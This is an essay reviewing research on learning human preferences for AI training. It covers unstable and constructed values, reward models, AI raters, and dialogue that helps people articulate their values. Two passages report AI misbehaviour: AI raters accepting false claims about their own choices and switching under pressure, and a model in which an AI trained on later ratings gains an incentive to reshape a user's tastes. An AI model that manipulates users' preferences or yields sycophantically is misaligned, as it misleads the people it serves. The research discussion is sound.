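The model can also describe unstable preferences. Economists use random-utility models, in which a person's valuation of each option varies from one occasion to the next and she picks whichever she values more at the time. Suppose she chooses A over B on 75% of occasions. The Bradley–Terry gap is then 1.10. This means she leans towards A, and we can use it to predict how often she will choose A in future, even if she had no stored answer. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be defensible, but say that this approach cannot distinguish it from non-attitudes or from the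 effects of wording and order.

Non-attitudes are probably the smaller problem. Someone who has no view and picks at random will choose A half the time, which gives a gap of zero between A and B, and that is about right for a person who doesn't care. Such guesses do harm mainly when a cue, such as the length of an answer, steers them in one direction.

Developers can also use richer models of noise. They can estimate how reliable each rater is or, as in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), let the score vary with circumstances that the data do not record. The paper shows that when such circumstances vary, ordinary preference learning works like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many others they beat. A strong preference then counts for too little. In one example, a few low-income students care a great deal about information on grants, but their judgments have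 too little influence on the score.

Some of the inconsistency may come from inattention. A rater who gives 91 to an answer that only repeats the prompt has probably not read it. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with content and framing. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain everything they found, but it could still explain a good part of it, and better pay or stricter checks might fix that part.

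### Which contexts should count?

The random-utility defence depends on which occasions the 75% is calculated from. If she chooses A on 75% of occasions in one format and 20% in another, each figure is valid for its format, but the overall figure depends on how often the developer uses each one. So the disagreement is about whether some set of contexts is the right one to average over.

A richer noise model does not settle this. Suppose the developer in the highway example records the format of every judgment and adds a bias term for each format. The true gap plus the choice bias must equal +0.71, and the true gap plus the matching bias must equal −3.18. These two equations have three unknowns, so opposite conclusions can fit the data perfectly. If choices are unbiased, the true gap is +0.71 and X wins. If the two biases are equal and opposite, the true gap is about −1.2 and Y wins.

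Sometimes the purpose of the question determines the missing assumption. A company that wants to know which of two answers its users will pick on a screen should average over screens like that one. For the commuting question in Fischhoff's easy case, most reasonable ways of asking will lead people to favour the same flat, so how they are weighted hardly matters. People can also easily agree that the order in which two answers appear shouldn't count.

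It is much less obvious whether a public decision about lives and money should follow people's choices or the exchange rates they give when matching. Here the developer has to decide which way of asking deserves more weight, and can't settle that from the judgments alone. The defenders of the standard model seem right about a lot of everyday training data, but wrong if they treat a score on a contested question as what people value no matter how they are asked.

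### Modelling how people decide

Perhaps we could do better by modelling how a person reaches her answer. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, using choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. In their model, a person first simplifies each fact about the patients, for instance by treating the number of dependents as "none" or "some". She then combines the simplified facts into a choice, using either the Bradley–Terry formula or a cruder rule.

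They fitted a separate model to each of 15 people in one study and 40 in another. One participant cared whether a patient had any dependents but not much about how many, and considered the years of life gained only if the patient had none. An ordinary weighted sum of the facts missed this pattern. Yet the two-stage model predicted choices hardly any better. Its accuracy was 90% in both studies, compared with 90% and 89% for the weighted sum. The advantage was larger, 89% to 85%, for simulated decision-makers that the researchers had programmed with such rules.

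Cousins and colleagues' axioms do not assume stable preferences, but one axiom requires that the order of the two options make no difference. Their data also come from a single format. A model like theirs might usefully show that people choose Program X because they stop at "it saves more lives", but somebody would still have to decide whether stopping there is a mistake.

The near tie in accuracy would not have surprised Fischhoff. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches*, an early report he co-authored, reviews studies of experts such as radiologists judging ulcers from X-rays. Weighted sums predicted the experts' decisions very well, even though the experts said they were doing something more complicated. Often it was enough to count the points for an option and subtract the points against it. The report calls such models "paramorphic", meaning that they reproduce a person's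 decisions without necessarily describing how she makes them. A reward model that predicts 90% of choices may be useful, but its accuracy is poor evidence that its scores correspond to anything the raters had in mind.

### Watching what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves, without asking it questions. It runs into a similar problem, because behaviour depends both on what a person wants and on how she turns her wants into actions.

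Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent what a person wants as a reward function and how those wants lead to choices as a planner. They assume that we know what the person would do in every situation, and prove that any reward function fits this behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. A woman who always takes the shorter commute may dislike travelling and choose well, love travelling and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and act from habit. More observation cannot help, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of her behaviour.

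Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the perverse ones, because they are simple too. Reversing the signs of the woman's goals and planning is enough to turn the sensible account of her into the one where she loves travelling and always fails. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account is more complicated than some of the absurd ones, because it has to include all her particular biases.

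People guess each other's wants fairly well, and Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour. They hope a few such assumptions and enough data will let a machine do the same. The theorem therefore does not rule out inverse reinforcement learning, but somebody has to supply the assumptions. We also cannot simply ask the woman which of her choices were mistakes, because people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

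### Written principles and AI raters

Human judgments now have a smaller role in some parts of training. Lambert notes that most training after a model's initial training on text has some notion of a correct answer, such as a solved equation or a program that passes its tests. Developers turn to preferences where there is no correct answer, as with the tone of a reply or the quality of a poem. Ghafouri and colleagues add that preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. So the judgments that remain are disproportionately the kind people are likely to construct when asked.

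Another approach, constitutional AI, trains a model to follow written principles. Ghafouri and colleagues argue, but did not test, that the same problem arises when people choose the principles, since "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" might get different levels of support. An advantage of principles is that people can read and debate them for months, and public discussion is one of Fischhoff's conditions for articulated values. But principles are general, so a model or a person still has to work out what they imply for a particular reply. When honesty conflicts with kindness, much of the construction happens at that step.

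Replacing human raters with AI raters does not remove the problem either. Wu had 15 language models choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu removed the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, six models still corrected the false statement, but DeepSeek-R1, one of the original nine, went from accepting it 1.5% of the time to 52%. The models gave in far more often to open pressure. When Wu said that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. These models are old by now, and newer ones may resist more.

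Even if an AI rater is perfectly consistent, developers need a standard for checking that it rates the right thing, and they usually use its agreement with people. If people's ratings of a greeting are arbitrary, high agreement on greetings doesn't show that the AI's ratings are right. On the reactor prompts, an AI rater that matched people closely would also have learned their sensitivity to wording.

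## Helping people work out their values, and the risk of steering them

If a person has only basic values, someone has to help her work out the specific preference that an agency or an AI developer wants, because collecting more answers from her won't produce it. Gregory and colleagues drew this conclusion for environmental surveys. They wanted survey designers to act as architects, "working to build a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. In their view, people have strong feelings about lakes and forests but don't think of them in dollars, so a survey has to be a kind of tutorial.

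### Building a value from its parts

If people had a dollar value in mind, we could judge a survey by how closely it matched that value. Gregory and colleagues think there is usually nothing to match, so they judge the process, using five criteria:

- It covers every aspect of the good that matters to people.
- Few people refuse to answer.
- It leaves out whatever the decision may not take into account. Under the US law on polluted sites, for example, people's anger at a careless company should not affect the value of the damage.
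- Experts supply the facts, and citizens supply only the values.
- The question fits the decision. If a polluter will pay for the damage, it makes little sense to ask what citizens could afford.

Their method breaks the value into parts. Suppose a company spills a pollutant into Lake Michigan. The analyst meets with three to ten groups that have an interest in the lake, such as environmentalists and the local Chamber of Commerce, each with three to seven people. Together they list everything that matters about the damage and tie each item to something measurable, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach. Each group scores every measure from 0 to 100 and says how much the full range of one matters compared with the full range of another. The analyst adds up the weighted scores, converts the total into dollars, and varies the scores and weights to see which ones change the result most.

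In theory the conversion needs only one item with a known price. Suppose 10 points of harm to fishing cost $3 million, and the spill did 30 points of harm to fishing and 60 to the beaches. The fishing loss is $9 million. If a group thinks the full range of beach damage matters twice as much as the full range of fishing damage, each beach point is worth $600,000 and the beaches add $36 million, for a total of $45 million. If the group thinks the two ranges matter equally, the total is $27 million.

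This approach suits people like the respondents who judged the 34 causes of death. They make the comparisons, and the dollar values come from a market. The analyst also checks that the comparisons are consistent. For example, someone who says that A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, should agree that A matters eight times as much as C.

Some of the improvement comes from the procedure itself, however. Gregory and colleagues find it hard to believe that anyone would give 2,000 and 4,000 dead fish the same score when asked about both. They are surely right, but a person who sees both numbers knows that 4,000 should score higher, and may raise its score whether or not she cares about the additional deaths. Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence that the procedure has reached the right ones. Gregory and colleagues admit that every method affects the values it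 elicits, but they defend theirs on the grounds that it leaves a written record other people can inspect. As far as they knew, nobody had yet used it to value environmental damage.

### A language model as the interviewer

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a language model to help people work out their values. They cite Fischhoff's 1991 article for the idea that reflection helps people turn latent values into concrete preferences. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, builds a separate reward model for each person.

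In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a blue figure behaved respectfully as it collected apples on a small grid, where each of four figures owned an orchard. The system showed each participant a few varied examples, and she said whether each was respectful and why. GPT-3.5, a language model far behind today's best, then listed features she might be relying on and suggested others. She explained why these did or didn't matter to her, and could go back to the start if the discussion had changed her mind. Next she judged an example for which the system's classification was uncertain. Finally, the system used the whole conversation to predict her judgments of new examples. In the second study, nine people did the same for a driverless car that had to choose whom to harm.

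Blair and colleagues compared the system to a version without the reflective dialogue, and to small neural networks trained on 30 labels from each person.

| Method | Accuracy on respect | Accuracy on car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Same system without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| A separate network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everybody | 48% | 77% |

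The dialogue helped in the first study, where guessing would score 50%. In the second, its advantage over the version without dialogue was borderline (p = .05), and the networks did much better than both. The dialogue system needed only six examples from each person, but this didn't save time. Participants spent over 18 minutes on average in the dialogue, while labelling 30 examples would have taken them about seven minutes at the pace they labelled afterwards.

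It is also unclear why the dialogue helped. Reflection may have helped people work out what they thought, or the system may simply have learned more about views they already held. Or people may have adopted features the system suggested, which would have made their later judgments easier for it to predict. In interviews, five participants in the first study described reconsidering what respect meant after seeing the suggestions. Blair and colleagues collected the test labels only after the dialogue, so they cannot tell how much anyone's views had changed.

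### Teaching raters the formula

Developers usually try to find a formula that fits people's judgments, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to influence people to judge in line with a given formula. Their raters compared short stretches of driving by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal.

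The algorithm uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but there are several ways to score a stretch of driving. Partial return adds up the points the vehicle collected, while regret measures how far its decisions fell short of the best ones available. For example, winning a lottery gives a higher partial return than losing it, but under regret, buying the ticket counts as a mistake whether or not it wins.

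Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions. They showed some raters the partial return or regret of each stretch, and trained others to work it out. For a third group, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). They checked whether the judgments matched the formula more closely, and whether an algorithm that learned from those judgments drove well more often.

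| Intervention | Formula | Raters (treated / control) | Closer to the formula? | Better driving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
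| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

In a version with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, neither new question had a significant effect in the intended direction. One of them was meant to draw raters towards a third formula but moved them significantly towards regret. Most of the groups were tiny, so these failures may be weak evidence. But showing or teaching people a formula clearly changes their judgments, and even rewording the question sometimes changes them.

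Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they leave a person's underlying reward function alone and change only how she uses it to compare options. This claim is easy to accept in their experiments, because they had taught every rater the point values. A rater who knows what a coin is worth has an articulated value, even if an experimenter gave it to her, and only has to express it.

But suppose she has no such function. We could train one group to judge the two highway programs by lives saved, and another by the cost of saving each life. The first group would choose Program X and the second Program Y. A formula could fit either set of judgments very well, but the fit would show only that people can follow instructions. If these people had no view on how to trade lives against money, the training gave them one, so it makes no sense to say that it left their reward function unchanged.

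Training raters is less worrying when their job is to apply somebody else's standard. For example, few people would object to a driving examiner learning at work what counts as a safe turn.

### Standards in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that most raters already judge replies against a standard, much as an examiner does. A rater who marks one reply as more helpful is making what they call a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment, about how good each reply is as a helpful reply, rather than saying which she would like to receive or which would be best for her overall. They therefore propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its role, and using preferences only as evidence of what those standards are. For a general-purpose assistant, they take the standard to be the ideal of a good assistant, which the people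 affected should negotiate and agree on.

What people would enjoy in a model can differ from what they think a good assistant should do. Most people might say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories, but it doesn't follow that they think a good assistant should generate them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe how people construct preferences. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, combines these evaluations if she can, and then decides. This resembles the Lake Michigan method, except that she may be unable to combine the evaluations. For example, someone choosing between a democracy where she may be poor and a richer country without political freedom may be unable to rank them. A good assistant would help her understand the choice and leave it to her, rather than invent a ranking.

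This describes paid rating better than the usual account does. It also removes part of the difficulty, because we no longer need to know whether a rater had a preference about a greeting, as long as she can apply the standard. But standards have the same weaknesses as written principles. Somebody still has to work out what a standard implies for a particular reply, and the wording of a question may affect which standards people support.

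Later work mostly accepts the criticism of preferences but differs on what should replace them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) says that standards for a role may override preferences in some circumstances. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that a ranking doesn't record why a person holds it, and proposes "thick" models of value that keep more of that information. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that training uses a snapshot of people's judgments while the people and their world keep changing. This is a problem for standards as well as preferences.

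*Reading the Room* (2026) proposes that models follow the norms a community currently adopts and enforces. This is hard because, in the paper's experiments, language models tended to copy behaviour that had nothing to do with a norm. A model that does this could turn a community's habits into rules.

### Measuring an AI's influence

An AI system that people use every day helps form the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) therefore treats a person's preferences and beliefs as things that change along with the outside world, depending on what the AI does and how its interface presents the options. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being within five limits. It should not set her immediate wants against her deeper commitments, leave her regretting the result, change her preferences too much or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less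 accurate. It should also keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

The limit on changing preferences needs a measure of influence. Write θ for her preferences at a given time, π for the AI's way of behaving and π₀ for a baseline, such as intervening as little as possible or, in education, a human tutor. Then

influence = d(E_π[θ], E_π₀[θ])

where E is the average she would be expected to reach under each, and d is a distance between them. Kanwal and Tran cap both the influence at any one time and its total.

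Nobody can observe what the same person would have wanted under the baseline, but researchers can compare groups. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment before the 2018 US elections, in which losing access to Facebook made people less politically polarized. They ran no experiments themselves, and leave open how to represent preferences, which distance measure to use and how much influence to allow.

The formula compares averages, so it could measure zero influence for an AI that was equally likely to push somebody to either extreme. Comparing the whole range of outcomes would fix this. The baseline is a harder problem because, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge, staying close to it doesn't protect people whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. And if someone had no specific preference to begin with, the formula may measure a large influence for both good help and manipulation.

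### The steering objection

If asking people what they value helps to form their values, whoever asks can steer those values. The philosopher Douglas MacLean made this argument about informed consent in an unpublished 1991 paper that Slovic describes. Many doctors had come to favour shared decision-making, in which the doctor gives information and advice and the patient decides. This is supposed to respect the patient's autonomy and protect the doctor from being accused of imposing a treatment.

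Both benefits depend on the patient having preferences of her own. If she forms them while the doctor describes the options, he has helped make the decision, and her consent doesn't relieve him of responsibility for it. His wording can influence her, since people are more likely to favour a treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the figures are equivalent. MacLean wanted a longer, more interactive conversation in which the doctor knows he is helping to construct a preference and avoids dominating the patient, but he gave no simple guidelines for doing this.

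Analysts who act as architects of people's values can also steer them. When groups disagree about the lake, Gregory and colleagues suggest that the analyst ask whether each would accept small changes that bring the totals closer together. In the example above, a group that agreed to treat beaches and fishing as equally important would reduce the bill by $18 million. An honest analyst might suggest this to reach a compromise, but one who works for the polluter would also have a financial reason to suggest it.

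Training can give an AI system an incentive to steer people's values. Kanwal and Tran summarise a model by Carroll and colleagues (2024) in which the AI's actions can change a person's reward function. Suppose a woman rates an evening with a novel 7 out of 10 and an evening of short videos 3. After a month of videos, she would rate the videos 9 and the novel 4. The AI should leave her tastes alone if it is judged by her first ratings, but change them if it is judged by her later ones. An AI trained to earn high ratings after the month would therefore have an incentive to change her tastes.

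Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that lets the AI act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function in the model. This rules out the conversion, because the woman's first ratings count against it. But it also rules out so many other actions that, according to Kanwal and Tran, it would probably often recommend doing nothing. The rule gives the canyon respondent much less protection than the woman, because the respondent has no earlier dollar value to compare with a later one.

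Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, considers the worry that powerful people could use such advisors to manipulate users. He replies that his design, if followed, should rule out interference by third parties. This may stop a company from manipulating users to sell them something, provided somebody enforces the design. It would not stop unintended steering, which might happen if GPT-3.5 suggested one feature of respect and not another.

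Bare questions also steer people, and they leave less of a record of how, so the risk of steering is not a good reason to go back to them. Some influence is fine, since people change their minds for good reasons when they talk to friends. Influence is a problem when it would work just as well without a good reason, or when it serves the person asking.

### What the safeguards miss

The simplest safeguard is to let people give no answer. This would catch many non-attitudes, though researchers tend to see little value in such answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded judgments marked "can't tell", and Gregory and colleagues count refusals against a method. But people who refuse may still value the thing they are asked about. In a survey on air quality that Gregory and colleagues cite, 35% of people refused to name a sum or said zero while showing on other scales that they valued the improvement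 strongly. Some people may refuse because they think they already have a right to clean air. The option also doesn't help when an interviewer has steered someone into a confident opinion, because that person won't use it.

Asking the same question again later reveals answers that depended on a passing mood or a stray cue. It misses steering that lasts, which is the most serious kind, and a person may repeat her answer only because she remembers it. It can also raise false alarms, because someone who has learned something new should sometimes change her answer.

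Asking a question in several ways better exposes the influence of a particular wording. If a patient chooses the same treatment whether its outcomes are described in terms of survival or death, we can be fairly confident that this wording didn't determine her choice. But every version of the question may leave out the same option or come from the same interested party. Asking one person repeatedly also encourages her to make her answers consistent, as markets may encourage consistent prices. And when the answers conflict, as with the highway programs, somebody still has to decide which to use.

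Perhaps the most appealing safeguard is to ask whether the person later endorses the result. Kanwal and Tran include this among their limits, but they judge the result by her preferences at the end, which the AI may have shaped. They also report that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak at first, so she might have endorsed the opposite result too. Slovic suggests that a strong rationale may protect a patient from regret. That would help the patient, but it would also make her lack of regret weaker evidence that the choice was right for her. Asking people in advance whether they accept the process would avoid some of these problems, though they may not foresee how it will change them.

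For a more direct check, Blair and colleagues could have asked people to define respect before the dialogue, then randomly given half of them one set of suggestions and the other half a different set. If the final definitions followed the suggestions, the system was supplying much of the answer. If they stayed close to each person's first definition, or developed in ways unrelated to the suggestions, it probably was not. Even this experiment would not show whether anyone was wrong to change her mind, because people also follow good suggestions.
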